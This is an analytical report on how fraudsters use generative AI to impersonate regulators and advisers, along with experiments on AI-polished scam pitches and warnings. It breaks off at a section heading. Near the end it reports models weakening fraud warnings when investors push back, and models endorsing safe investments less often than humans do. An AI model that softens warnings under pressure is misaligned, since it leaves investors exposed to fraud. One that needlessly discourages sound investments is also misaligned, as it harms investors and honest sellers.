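AI helps fraudsters more with language. Investors can no longer rely on typing errors to identify a scam, according to *Sorry, Your Adviser May Be a Fake*, a September 2026 advisory from NASAA, the association of North American state and provincial regulators. If a target asks why the licence number does not match the company's address, a fraudster can also use an LLM to send an official-looking explanation within minutes. Ordinary templates can fill in a name and an amount, but they cannot answer a question nobody anticipated.

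Generative AI also makes it easier to produce many different documents, though the August 2026 cases suggest that some fraudsters have not used it this way. The SEC alleges that the 38 entities reported ownership structures and figures identical or nearly identical to those of many other supposed advisers, which looks like copying. An LLM could have written a different plausible history for each company, making the filings harder to connect.

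The clearest benefit of generative AI to forgers is probably that they can invent people. They can put an AI-generated face on a staff badge instead of a stolen photo, which a reverse image search could trace to its owner. They can also use the same face on a social media profile and, with more effort, in a video call, so that each fake seems to support the others.

Checking with the supposed issuer exposes a flawless forgery as easily as a crude one. FINRA advises people to contact the regulator directly, using details they have looked up themselves. The SEC has a phone line that connects callers to its staff by name, so anyone can check whether a message came from its apparent sender. Records that fraudsters file themselves are harder to catch, because they do appear on the official website.

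### Officials faked in live calls

The SEC was already warning in 2018 about impostors who used its name and pretended to help investors buy stock, so live AI impersonation has to be compared with what fraudsters managed without AI.

In April 2026 FINRA warned that "in some cases" fraudsters use cloned voices and deepfake video to impersonate its executives in real-time phone or video calls. They then ask for money or suggest that FINRA guarantees an investment. The alert describes what FINRA believes criminals have already done, rather than what they could do, as many alerts do. It doesn't identify victims or give dates, losses or the number of cases.

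FINRA is in a good position to confirm that the calls were fake, because it can ask its executives whether they made them. Confirming that the callers used AI would require a recording, because a target who has never heard the executive speak cannot tell a cloned voice from an actor's. This report therefore treats the alert's claim of AI use as an allegation.

Two weeks before that alert, FINRA's head of complex investigations told Congress that criminals were using generative AI to impersonate brokerage firms and regulators, including FINRA and the SEC. His written testimony, *Statement of Bryan Smith* (Smith, 2026), supports this with three earlier alerts, two from FINRA and one from the SEC. When officials cite earlier alerts as evidence for new warnings, a few observations can look like many independent ones.

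Beltran (2026), in *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise*, describes a victim who received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the secretary to Singapore's cabinet and invited him to a private meeting. On the Zoom call he saw what looked like Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the president, a cabinet minister and foreign dignitaries discussing funding connected with the Strait of Hormuz. The fake Wong thanked him for attending. A fake lawyer then took over the call, and the victim lost S$4.9 million (US$3.8 million).

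That one payment is more than a quarter of the total the SEC traced in the Morocoin case. Faking a meeting full of politicians takes preparation, which makes much more sense when the target has millions to lose than when they have a few thousand.

The call may have required less live AI than it seems to. Fraudsters can play recorded deepfakes into a video meeting, and they can prepare a speech that ends by thanking the guest in advance. The lawyer, who dealt with the payment, may have been a real person on camera. Altering a face and voice while someone speaks is harder, although the CFTC warned that fraudsters can do this too. Based on Beltran's report alone, the use of AI in Singapore is an inference. Confirming it and identifying which parts were live would require a forensic examination of a recording.

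How much a live deepfake helps an impostor depends on what the target already knows. Most Singaporeans know Wong's face and voice, so an impostor without AI could hardly have impersonated him on video. Few American investors would recognise a FINRA executive, but a cautious investor could look up the executive's picture during the call, and a deepfake would match it, unlike an actor. Asking to see someone on video used to be a reasonable way to expose an impostor, but it is now much less reliable.

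Cloning the voice of an investor's own adviser is more worrying, because the investor knows the voice and already trusts the adviser with money. NASAA warns that an unexpected call from an adviser could be a deepfake and suggests contacting the adviser directly. It describes no case of this happening, so for now the risk is inferred from what the technology can do.

### Why AI use may be missing from the case files

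Few investment frauds reach a court. Smith cites a finding that three in four people who lose money to online criminals never report it to the authorities. Even when a fraud is reported, regulators need someone to sue. In the SEC's cases against Morocoin and the eight entities, the fraudsters had registered companies in US states, which gave the SEC a defendant and a court with jurisdiction. A caller who uses a cloned voice and a crypto wallet leaves no company to sue. The SEC's cases would therefore include many false filings and few cloned officials even if live impersonation were common.

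The cases are also old by the time they become public. Ichcoin's scheme was running in January 2024, SEC staff wrote to the company that April to question its filing, and the SEC sued 28 months later. The Morocoin clubs also began recruiting in January 2024, and the SEC sued almost two years afterwards. These filings describe the tools fraudsters had in 2024, and AI has improved greatly since. The November 2026 case is more useful because the alleged fraud continued until May 2026, but the methods CoinLab describes are still WhatsApp groups, forged certificates and misleading filings.

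Lawyers often have no reason to investigate whether AI was used. To win the Ichcoin case, the SEC has to show that the company made false statements in a form and failed to hand over its records, so it doesn't matter whether someone made the certificate with an image editor or an AI model. In the Morocoin case, a doctored photograph of a famous investor could have supported the same charges as a deepfake. When the defendants are shell companies that never answer the complaint, no opposing expert examines the videos.

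The case files also contain no comparison group. On average, Morocoin's known victims lost at least $169,000 each, while victims of the eight entities lost about $25,000. This difference is not good evidence that Morocoin's deepfakes increased losses, because the Morocoin figure covers only investors whose payments the SEC had traced, and people with the largest losses may be the most likely to come forward. The two operations also sold different tokens to different people. In total, the eight entities took more than twice as much money as Morocoin, with no reported use of deepfakes.

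## What investigators found inside working scam operations

Court filings describe investment frauds long after they have ended. Some investigators study scams more directly by joining a chat group while it is still recruiting, taking apart the scam's app, or interviewing people who worked for the operation. AI developers can also look up what scammers typed into their models. Each method covers only a few operations, usually ones that somebody found striking enough to write about, so the findings are better evidence of how scammers use AI than of how many scams use it.

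### OPCOPRO, from text message to app

In January 2026 the security company Check Point published an investigation of OPCOPRO, an investment club scam that began targeting people in October 2025. The first contact was often a text message claiming to be from a well-known financial firm. It promoted a "skyrocketing" stock that would supposedly return more than 70%, and linked to a WhatsApp group. The firm told Check Point that it had nothing to do with the message. The scam reached other victims through Google advertisements or Telegram.

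The WhatsApp group had about 90 members and ran in fluent Hebrew. Two supposed experts led it, answering questions and posting market commentary, trade summaries and reports that they attributed to well-known banks. Check Point found no trace of either expert on LinkedIn or in professional databases. The other members also looked doubtful. Check Point could not reach their internet phone numbers, which caller-ID databases listed under unrelated names. Nobody in the group ever disagreed with anyone, and some members messaged newcomers privately to describe their own profits.

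The group reported its winning trades only after the market had closed. One was in a US stock, VTRS, at a price the stock never reached that day. Anyone could have caught the lie by looking up the day's prices, but few people check a tip that seems to have already made money.

The experts then introduced OPCOPRO as a US-registered financial company with international operations. They pointed to its company registration, SEC filings and listing as a money services business, all self-filed records like those the Morocoin platforms relied on. They also claimed a partnership with Oppenheimer Holdings, a real US brokerage group. Five OPCOPRO websites, all registered between August and December 2025, repeated these claims, as did press releases on sites that publish them without checking. A victim who searched for the name would have found what looked like independent confirmation.

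After some weeks, the experts offered selected members an "institutional" AI trading platform and promised returns of 370% to 700% within a few months. Victims installed it from Apple's or Google's app store, entered their ID number, uploaded a photo of their ID, and deposited money by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

When Check Point examined the app's code, it found none for trading, market data or managing a portfolio. The app worked like a web browser that could open only one address, a server the fraudsters controlled, so they could show any victim any balance and change it whenever they wanted. The code contained nothing malicious for a virus scanner to detect. By the time Check Point published its findings, Google had removed the app, but Apple still offered it. Check Point lists the fraudsters' crypto wallets but gives no total for victims or losses.

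### Whether an LLM ran the chat group

Check Point examined the app, the websites and the press releases directly, but it is less certain about the role of AI. It says "we assess" that the fraudsters used LLMs and other generative tools to produce the personas and keep the group talking. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Truman Show Operation Industrializes Investment Fraud* omits this hedge and describes the experts and members as AI-generated.

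The best sign that a language model wrote the messages is that they sometimes switched language in mid-sentence or had a stray Arabic or English word in the Hebrew. Check Point attributes this to a multilingual model mixing up languages, and a Hebrew speaker typing by hand would rarely do it. But a worker who spoke no Hebrew could have sent the same messages by pasting in the output of a translation program, in which case a person still decided what to say.

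Check Point also noticed that the messages arrived instantly and had no typos or slang, though prepared scripts would look the same. It counts the false trade prices as possible "hallucinations", the invented facts that LLMs sometimes produce, but fraudsters made up profits long before LLMs existed. The profile pictures had odd lighting and overly regular faces, which is reasonable evidence that someone used an image generator but doesn't show who wrote the messages.

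Check Point also has a commercial reason to present the fraud as new and highly automated, since its write-up recommends its phone security software, Harmony Mobile, to companies whose employees might fall for a similar scheme. However, it published enough detail for others to check much of its work. LLM use in OPCOPRO remains an inference, and proving it would require access to the fraudsters' own server or an AI company's account records.

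Check Point argues that running such a group by hand would take a large, disciplined workforce, but organised crime groups in Southeast Asia have one.

### What scam workers told interviewers

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around the region's scam compounds between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Their business was romance baiting, in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance by text for weeks and then steers the target to a fake crypto platform. It starts differently from an investment club scam but ends in much the same way, with invented profits, withdrawal fees and frozen accounts.

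The researchers mapped an operation of about 300 staff in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. About 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust. They followed playbooks, and one survivor described copying and pasting scripted dialogue. The remaining 13% persuaded victims to pay, laundered the money, ran the technology and managed everyone else.

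Once workers had won a target's trust, they passed the target to these senior staff. An LLM could in principle take over the scripted part without anyone having to redesign the rest. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, but the figure comes from a single site.

From late 2024, the researchers also asked about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, and 30 said they were told to use it through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

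Workers mainly used ChatGPT to polish rough drafts into a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to write replies to victims' messages that they pasted in. Brief video calls with a face-swapping tool were also common, to reassure targets who wanted to see the person they were talking to.

Automation was much rarer. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described any one of the early trials, which included generating varied opening messages and having one worker use an LLM to answer several victims at once. The researchers found reports of automated first contact, but none of an LLM running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. Insiders said this was mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying an AI company for each message.

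The 34 interviews are better evidence that the practice is widespread than that it is universal. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample is not random, and any interviewees from the same compound would be describing the same workplace. The researchers took notes instead of recording, to keep the interviewees safe. Still, workers with no obvious reason to exaggerate ChatGPT's role gave similar accounts of how they used it, which is stronger evidence than an outsider's reading of a chat log.

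The interviews also suggest simpler explanations for much of what Check Point saw. Workers pasting from scripts would explain the polished, uniform messages. A team leader told a survivor of a Cambodian compound that a copy of a trading website, including its source code, cost a little over $200 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Copied code could explain a generic app and websites full of dead links just as well as AI-written code could. Identities for setting up fake profiles cost $70 to $100. At these prices, the technology is a trivial expense compared with the hundreds of people who talk to victims.

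### What AI developers found in scammers' accounts

AI developers can see the requests and the answers, so they can confirm directly that a scammer used their model, which Check Point could not do. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, however, and must trust the company's judgement about who was behind an account. Each developer also sees only the use of its own models and can report only the accounts it catches.

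OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes groups, probably in Cambodia and Nigeria, that posed as investment firms and led people from advertisements to private chats and then to fake trading platforms. They used ChatGPT mostly to write and translate messages, produce website and social media content, and do basic research. One Cambodian group also had it write detailed biographies of invented investment experts and employees, and posts in their voices. According to OpenAI, all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to run existing schemes faster and on a larger scale.

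Another group, also probably in Cambodia, shows how a crowd like OPCOPRO's can be created. It sent text messages in bulk to US phone numbers, including one to an OpenAI investigator. The message led to a WhatsApp group named after a legitimate investment firm, where half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One played the expert, and the others played investors with varying degrees of confidence. The friendly debate was scripted, and OpenAI could see that the scammers had used an LLM to translate all of it from Chinese in one block.

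Stylistic clues like those Check Point relied on may not last. OpenAI found Cambodian scammers telling ChatGPT to remove em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. After WhatsApp banned one operation's groups, the scammers generated messages blaming the bans on false reports from a competitor.

The clearest case of faked official authority is a recovery scam in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). Scammers probably based in Cambodia posed as at least six invented law firms and impersonated real lawyers. They also had a fake website for the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the button for filing a complaint led to a Telegram account. They told fraud victims that the International Criminal Court supervised their work and that they would charge nothing until they had recovered the money, but then asked for a 15% "service fee" or a deposit in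 advance.

These scammers used ChatGPT to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card and false attorney registration records. Activity on the scammers' own ChatGPT account shows that the card was AI-generated. None of the SEC's cases includes this kind of evidence for a forged certificate. The scammers still used ChatGPT most often to translate, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. OpenAI could not verify how much money they took.

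OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a Cambodian network that combined several schemes. Some workers used dating profiles to lead people into crypto or gold investments, while others posed as police officers and demanded fines for invented crimes. They generated images of forged passports, legal notices and share-purchase confirmations, along with a fake crypto trading screen. The network also used ChatGPT to keep records of its workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, though OpenAI could not establish any individual's circumstances. The network was still advertising for "chatters" and docking their pay in 2026, so it had not replaced them with software.

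Two other cases were more automated, although neither was an investment fraud. In a fake dating service aimed at Indonesian men, which OpenAI also exposed in February 2026, social media ads led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It sorted the men by what they wanted and sent them to Telegram, where human staff and automated tools both messaged them. A human "mentor" then used ChatGPT to write messages pressing each man to pay for a series of tasks. Judging by their own messages, the scammers appeared to be dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

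Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported a romance scam bot in August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and told users that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. The studio made its money by selling the in-app coins that users needed to keep chatting.

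Those figures amount to nearly 170,000 messages a day. If a person could send 500 in a shift, a generous guess, sending them all would take about 340 people on duty every day. The studio also employed people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media, which convinced users that the apps were genuine. Another model suggested replies for these workers to tap.

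Anthropic had trouble spotting the fraud from the conversations because the instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-play service. A fully automated investment scam might hide in the same way, and a scammer who runs an open model on his own computers leaves no record with any company. Developers' reports could therefore miss the most automated schemes while catching many workers who paste messages into ChatGPT.

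### Takings with and without AI suppliers

Crypto payments leave a public record, so analysts can compare how much money different scams take. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, gave the US Senate's ageing committee figures from Chainalysis, a company that sells blockchain-tracing software. Chainalysis looked for scams whose wallets had paid Chinese-language vendors, many of them on Telegram, that sell face-swapping software, deepfake tools and LLMs.

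| Measure | Paid an AI vendor in crypto | No such payment found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takings per scam | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Median takings per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
| Average incoming transfers per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

Scams that paid AI vendors took far more money than those that didn't. Burns Koven interprets the larger number of payments as a sign that AI lets scammers manage more victims at once, and the larger sums as a sign that it makes them more persuasive. The table only weakly supports the second interpretation. Takings and transfers per day are both about nine times higher for scams that paid AI vendors, so the typical payment is about $135 in both groups. This estimate is rough because it divides a median by an average. It suggests that scams linked to AI vendors received more payments, but doesn't show whether they contacted more people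 or convinced a larger share of them.

The more basic problem is selection. Large operations have more money to spend on tools and leave more transactions for analysts to trace, and they would probably take more money from victims than small ones even without AI. The group with no visible AI payments also includes AI users. Burns Koven acknowledges that many scams buy AI tools through ordinary payment channels that do not appear on the blockchain. A compound whose workers use ChatGPT accounts paid for by card would count as having no AI link.

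Other figures in the same testimony show how misleading such comparisons can be. By the same kind of calculation, scams that buy social media accounts in bulk are 238 times more effective in dollar terms than regular scams, and those that use phishing kits, ready-made packages for building fake websites, are 688 times more effective. A small-time fraudster could not expect to multiply his income by 238 just by buying a batch of accounts. These figures mostly reflect the difference between professional operations and amateurs, and the AI figures probably do too, to some extent.

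A fairer test would track the same scams before and after their first payment to an AI vendor and compare them with similar scams that never paid one. Chainalysis has the transaction dates to do this. The test would still have to account for the possibility that scams buy AI when they are already growing.

### Whether AI replaces workers or assists them

Some analysts think AI has already replaced scam workers. In The Block's *AI adoption in crypto crime rose 40% over the past year* (2026), Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, another blockchain-tracing company, says a single subscriber can now do work that once needed a whole team. TRM found that the share of crypto scam reports involving AI had grown as much as 13-fold since 2022. Like the police and FBI counts, that figure depends on what people notice and report, and does not measure how many workers a scam employs.

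Wherever investigators have seen who was behind the chats in an investment scam, they have found workers using AI to translate and draft. One person with an AI subscription can produce the website, the expert's biography and the forged card. OPCOPRO could be an example, since Check Point did not establish how many people ran it.

LLMs that assist workers can still reduce the number needed. If an LLM lets one person handle three times as many conversations, an operation can reach the same number of targets with a third of the staff, or three times as many with the same staff. The trials that Gressel and colleagues describe, in which one worker answers several victims at once, are consistent with this. Translation has a similar effect, because a worker who speaks only Chinese can now write to a pensioner in Italy without the compound having to find an Italian speaker.

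Cost probably helps explain why scam operations used AI to assist workers before they used AI agents to chat with victims. A worker can use an ordinary ChatGPT account for free or for a small fixed fee. A chat agent needs paid access that charges by the amount of text, and the model has to reread its instructions and much of the earlier conversation before each reply, so the cost adds up when a scam takes weeks.

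As a hypothetical example, if a coerced worker costs a compound $20 a day to house, feed and guard and handles 40 conversations, each conversation costs 50 cents a day. An agent that costs $1 per conversation per day is too expensive, but if model prices fall tenfold, it costs 10 cents, less than the worker. Agents also don't need housing that police can raid. Gressel and colleagues expect falling prices and pressure on the compounds to lead eventually to automation of most of the work, and in their week-long experiment an LLM agent won more trust than trained human partners did. Their interviews ended in 2025, so the finding that workers were cheaper may already be out of date. At least one business, which ran the dating apps that Anthropic found in April 2026, could afford to automate most of its conversations, although it earned money from every few messages and did not have to wait weeks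 for a deposit.

Labour costs matter much less at the end of the scam, when someone has to talk the victim into paying. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compounds give this stage only to their most skilled people, because a mistake can waste weeks of work. Victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so saving a few dollars in labour isn't worth the risk of losing a victim. Compounds will probably keep people in that role until they believe an AI agent would persuade more victims to pay.

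## Experiments on AI-written pitches and investor warnings

Large scam operations tend to buy more AI tools and also take more money, so researchers can't tell from records of real scams how much of the money the tools brought in. In experiments, researchers avoid this problem by randomly choosing which pitch each participant sees. Experiments are somewhat less realistic, though, because researchers can't let participants lose their savings to a fraud.

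### The Ontario trial

The most direct test of AI-made investment pitches is a randomised trial by the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC), the Canadian province's investment regulator, and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. The OSC published *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* in September 2024, so the trial predates current models by more than two years.

The 2,010 participants, all adults living in Canada, each had to divide all of a simulated $10,000 among six posts in a mock social media feed. Three posts promoted legitimate investments: an exchange-traded fund (ETF), which is a basket of assets that trades like a single share; a robo-adviser, which chooses investments automatically; and a cryptocurrency. The other three promoted fraudulent offers of similar kinds. Participants' payment depended partly on how their investments performed over 12 simulated months.

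The OSC randomly assigned participants to four groups. One saw conventional scam posts based on real ones, and another saw "AI-enhanced" versions made with cheap or free tools. A third group saw the AI-enhanced versions after a short educational post from a trusted source, which showed an example of a scam and listed common warning signs. The last group saw the AI-enhanced versions with a simulated browser plug-in that labelled suspicious posts yellow or red and gave an estimated probability of fraud.

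| Group | People | Average put into fraudulent posts | Average portfolio after 12 simulated months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scams | 480 | $4,361 | $6,485 |
| AI-enhanced scams | 530 | $5,328 | $5,373 |
| AI-enhanced scams after a lesson | 511 | $4,771 | $6,014 |
| AI-enhanced scams with labels | 489 | $3,682 | $7,266 |

Participants who saw the AI-enhanced scams put 22% more money into fraud than those who saw the conventional ones. The OSC gives the increase as 9 percentage points of the $10,000, after adjusting for age, gender, investment knowledge and whether people already invested. The full report misprints the 22% as a "2% increase" in one place, but the OSC's web summary gives 22%, which matches the group averages. Allowing for chance, the true difference for these particular posts is probably between 15% and 30%.

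An equal split of the money among the six posts would have put $5,000 into fraud. Participants put somewhat less than that into conventional scams and slightly more into AI-enhanced ones. They had a modest ability to avoid the cruder scams, and the AI enhancements seem to have removed it.

Participants who knew more about finance invested less in both kinds of scam, but the gap was smaller for AI-enhanced ones. Those who answered all three knowledge questions correctly put $3,930 into conventional scams and $5,379 into AI-enhanced ones, an increase of 37%. For those who answered none correctly, the increase was 13%, from $5,104 to $5,789. Knowledgeable investors may have relied on clues that the AI tools removed, but the OSC warns that its sample was too small for comparisons of this kind.

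A 22% increase is also much smaller than the 4.5-fold gap Chainalysis found between scams that paid AI vendors and those that didn't. The trial measured only how well posts persuaded a fixed audience, and fraudsters may gain more from reaching more people. Still, the difference would make sense if much of the Chainalysis gap came from comparing professional operations with amateurs.

### What made the posts "AI-enhanced"

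The OSC changed several things at once. For the ETF, it used a generative AI tool to correct the errors in the conventional post and make the text more attractive and persuasive. For the automated trading service, it wrote a post around the promise of an AI-driven algorithm. For the cryptocurrency, it made a polished AI-generated video with a testimonial from a "respected industry expert".

The AI-enhanced posts differed from the conventional ones in wording, theme and medium, and the trading post also promised profits from AI. The 22% increase covers all three posts together, so it doesn't separate the effect of using AI to make the posts from the effect of promising AI profits.

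All three conventional posts contained grammar or formatting errors that any careful editor could have corrected. The trial shows that polished fraudulent posts attract more money than sloppy ones, and that cheap AI tools can do the polishing. To test whether AI is more effective than a competent fraudster, researchers would need to show another group posts by a skilled human copywriter.

None of the posts included a forged licence or a real person's likeness. The OSC considered it inappropriate to test deepfakes and suggested that they could pose an even greater risk. The trial therefore measured how appealing AI-made advertising is without the false authority that regulator impersonators and clone firms rely on.

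Participants also had to invest all their simulated money, so someone who distrusted all six posts still had to choose among them. In real life that person could scroll past. The result shows how people divide money they must invest, but not how many would have responded to a scam. The OSC argues that the effect of AI could be much greater outside the trial, where the potential losses are real. But people may be more careful with their own savings than with simulated money in a task that took a median of five and a half minutes.

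### How the lesson and the labels worked

The lesson reduced the amount put into AI-enhanced scams by 10%, which offset a little over half of the increase that AI had caused. Participants saw it immediately before the posts, when they were most likely to remember it. The browser labels reduced the amount by 31%, to less than people had put into conventional scams. The lesson also cut the share of people who invested in at least one scam by 4%, and the labels cut it by 18%.

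The simulated plug-in labelled all three scams, which a real tool might not manage. It also put a yellow label on one legitimate post that shared a feature with scams. The OSC's averages show roughly what that mistake did:

money in all labelled posts = $2,406 (red) + $2,333 (yellow) = $4,739

money in the labelled legitimate post = $4,739 − $3,682 (the three scams) = $1,057

Legitimate posts attracted an average of $1,557 each in the group that saw AI-enhanced scams without labels. The label seems to have cut investment in the legitimate post by about a third, about the same as its effect on the scams. This estimate is rough because the post may have been less popular than the other two even without a label.

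Posts with yellow labels and posts with red labels attracted similar amounts of money, so the OSC suggested that people respond more to the presence of a warning than to its content. That is plausible, but the OSC did not assign the colours at random, and the comparison depends on how many posts had each colour. If the suggestion is right, a tool that flags many honest firms as "medium risk" could harm them nearly as much as calling them frauds.

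Most of the money that labels drove away went to the two unlabelled posts, which attracted about $2,631 each. The trial probably exaggerates this shift because participants had to put the money somewhere. But a real tool might miss some frauds, such as a clone firm that copies an honest company's text, and these could benefit in the same way. A 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, summarised by the OSC, found that people judged unlabelled news headlines more accurate when other headlines had warnings, whether or not the unlabelled ones were true.

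A label's effect may also depend on who issues it. In another experiment the OSC reviews, a label attributed to AI reduced people's intention to share false headlines by 22%, while one attributed to fact-checking journalists reduced it by 43%. Sharing a headline is very different from investing, so this result shows only that a warning's source can matter.

### How quickly fraud lessons fade

In May 2019 researchers at FINRA's investor education foundation and the University of Southern California tested short fraud lessons on 1,976 US adults (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021, *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*). One group watched a three-minute video about five techniques that fraudsters use, such as posing as a legitimate expert or creating urgency. Another group read the same information, and a third received no lesson. Everyone then rated from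 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one.

People who had no lesson gave the fraudulent offers an average rating of 5.41, slightly above the 5.14 they gave the legitimate offer. The average for the fraudulent offers was 44% lower (3.03) among people who read the lesson and 41% lower (3.21) among those who watched it. Ratings of the legitimate offer were only 12% and 7% lower, so the lessons mostly made people better at telling the offers apart. The fraudulent offers used several of the techniques that the lesson had just described, which probably made them easier to spot.

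Six months later, the researchers retested 1,780 of the participants. Those who had received one lesson were no better at resisting fraud than those who had received none. Half of the people given a lesson in the first round had also received a second after three months, in the format they had not yet seen. This group was 10% less willing to invest in the frauds than people with no lesson, according to a summary by Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021).

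That is less than a quarter of the initial effect, and the reason is unclear. The second lesson may have reinforced the first, or it may have helped only because it was more recent. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to test some people three months after a single lesson.

The lessons also helped some people much more than others. After six months, the researchers found no benefit among participants with low financial literacy or among the third with the lowest cognitive ability. Participants with lower literacy who had only read the text saw a lower chance of losing money in the frauds than people with no lesson did. Every group, including those who had two lessons, was still more willing to invest in the frauds than in the legitimate offers.

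Other experiments suggest that warnings work best when they are recent and specific. Burke and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which past fraud victims received a warning by phone and then a sales pitch two to four weeks later. The warning helped most when it covered the same scheme as the pitch. The OSC describes an interactive lesson that improved people's ability to identify scams by 5% to 15%, but the effect had disappeared ten days later.

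Investment clubs are a difficult case for this kind of education, because members may spend weeks with a friendly "professor" before anyone asks them for a large sum. None of these experiments tested whether a warning still works after weeks of such contact. Researchers at the University of Mannheim registered a trial of short lessons about investment tips on social media, *Effects of Brief Educational Interventions on Learning to Critically Assess Investment Tips* (2026), which they planned to finish in December 2026. The trial covers both hidden self-interest and fraudulent intent.

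Regulators often advise people to check a seller's record. Ko, Rao and Venkat (2019), in *Encouraging Broker and Adviser Background Checks*, randomly varied tweets that urged investors to look up their adviser. Tweets that appealed to people's hopes, mistrust or fear of loss did no better than a plain informational one. Short, simple instructions seemed to attract the most clicks to the SEC's website. The study measured attention to the tweets but not whether they helped anyone avoid fraud.

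### Asking an AI model for a second opinion

AI can also warn investors. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection and Resistance to Motivated Investor Pressure* (Powdthavee, 2026), seven LLMs and 1,201 members of the public acted as advisers to an investor who asked about legitimate, high-risk or fraudulent investments. The human advisers endorsed the fraudulent investments 13% to 14% of the time, while the models never did so in their first reply.

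Victims often defend a scheme they already believe in, so Powdthavee also had the investor push back. The models rarely went on to endorse a fraud, but some weakened their warnings. Warnings from GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, weakened by an average of 2.3 points on a five-point scale, while those from the Claude and Gemini models became slightly stronger. Between 16% and 26% of the human advisers stopped warning the investor, depending on the type of fraud and how the investor had first asked.

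The models also endorsed safe investments, such as an index fund, less often than the human advisers did (44% of the time, compared with 78%). As with the yellow label in Ontario, some of the protection may also hurt honest sellers.

The fraudulent pitches in this experiment contained clues, such as impossible returns or a fraudulent structure. The models' warnings were weakest when returns were implausible but looked credible. A pitch from a clone of a licensed firm might contain no such clue if it offers an ordinary return, so the adviser would have to compare the seller's contact details with the official register. People who trust their investment club may also never think to ask for advice.

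### Claims of official approval

*Regulatory Certification, Risk Factor Disclosure, and Investor Behavior* (Cox and de Goeij, 2020) reports the closest experiment to a test of faked approval, though it used real approval. Cox and de Goeij worked with the Dutch financial markets regulator, which surveyed investors about advertisements that mentioned its oversight more or less prominently. Before a company sells securities to the public, the regulator approves its prospectus, the document that describes the offer. Approval means that the prospectus is complete, consistent and understandable, not that the investment is good.

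Prominent references to the regulator increased people's willingness to invest by 10% and reduced perceived risk by 5.9%. Experienced investors also became less likely to look for further information. These investors gave weight to an official step that told them almost nothing about the offer. Fraudsters who cite a self-filed record rely on the same mistake, and the Dutch result suggests that experience may not protect people from it.

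A trusted name can have a similar effect. Agnew, Gropper and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Organizational Trust on Investors' Expectations and Allocations*, showed people index funds that differed only in the organisation named on them. People expected higher returns and less risk of loss from funds with trusted names. Separately from its effect on those beliefs, trust added 5 to 13 percentage points to the share of money that people put into the fund. A clone firm that copies a trusted company's name could presumably gain some of this advantage, although the experiment involved no deception about who ran the funds.

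Personal credentials can also lead people to trust bad advice. Blanton's *Are We Able to Judge Financial Advisers?* describes an experiment in which people compared two advisers on four topics, with credentials shown for only one adviser each time. Participants more often trusted the adviser with credentials, whether the advice was good or bad. Advisers who began with good advice on easy topics could also give bad advice on hard ones without losing participants' trust. Fraudulent investment clubs similarly offer a few winning tips before making a large request.

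Certificates do not always increase trust, however. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing inherited money through an automated adviser. Telling them that a reliable agency had certified the adviser as unbiased had almost no effect on their trust or on how much they invested. One possible reason is that people know what a financial regulator does but not what a certificate for unbiased software is worth. The participants were also imagining an online banking service, which they may already have trusted enough that a certificate added little.

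Evidence from real victims suggests the opposite but is harder to interpret. In a FINRA Foundation survey, people who thought a fraudster seemed "official" were more likely to respond and to lose money. Looking official may work, but people who paid may also remember the fraudster as more convincing than people who hung up did.

No published experiment appears to have measured how persuasive a false licence is on its own. The Dutch study tested true statements. The FCA's cryptocurrency research, described by Belton, Sheth and colleagues in *Cryptoasset regulation and consumer decision-making*, varied whether participants read that a whole class of products was "regulated".

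Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the Ontario trial. Four groups of participants would see the same fraudulent offer, with or without a false licence and in a plain or AI-polished version. If the polish increased investment much more when the offer included a false licence, generative AI would be making the faked approval more persuasive. The same effect with or without the licence would mean that AI was only improving the advertisement in general.

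With about 500 people in each group, as in Ontario, researchers could expect to detect a difference of roughly $500 between any two groups, half the size of the effect the OSC found for AI. Participants would also need a mock register to search and the option of keeping their money. Researchers could then see whether a false licence prompts people to check the seller or makes them feel that they don't need to.

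## Experiments on chat agents and cloned voices

The Ontario trial tested posts that people read once. Scammers who run a fake investment club or pose as an official also have to hold a conversation, sometimes for weeks. Chat agents and synthetic voices could both be used for this, and researchers have mostly studied them in separate experiments.

### A week of texting with a person and an LLM

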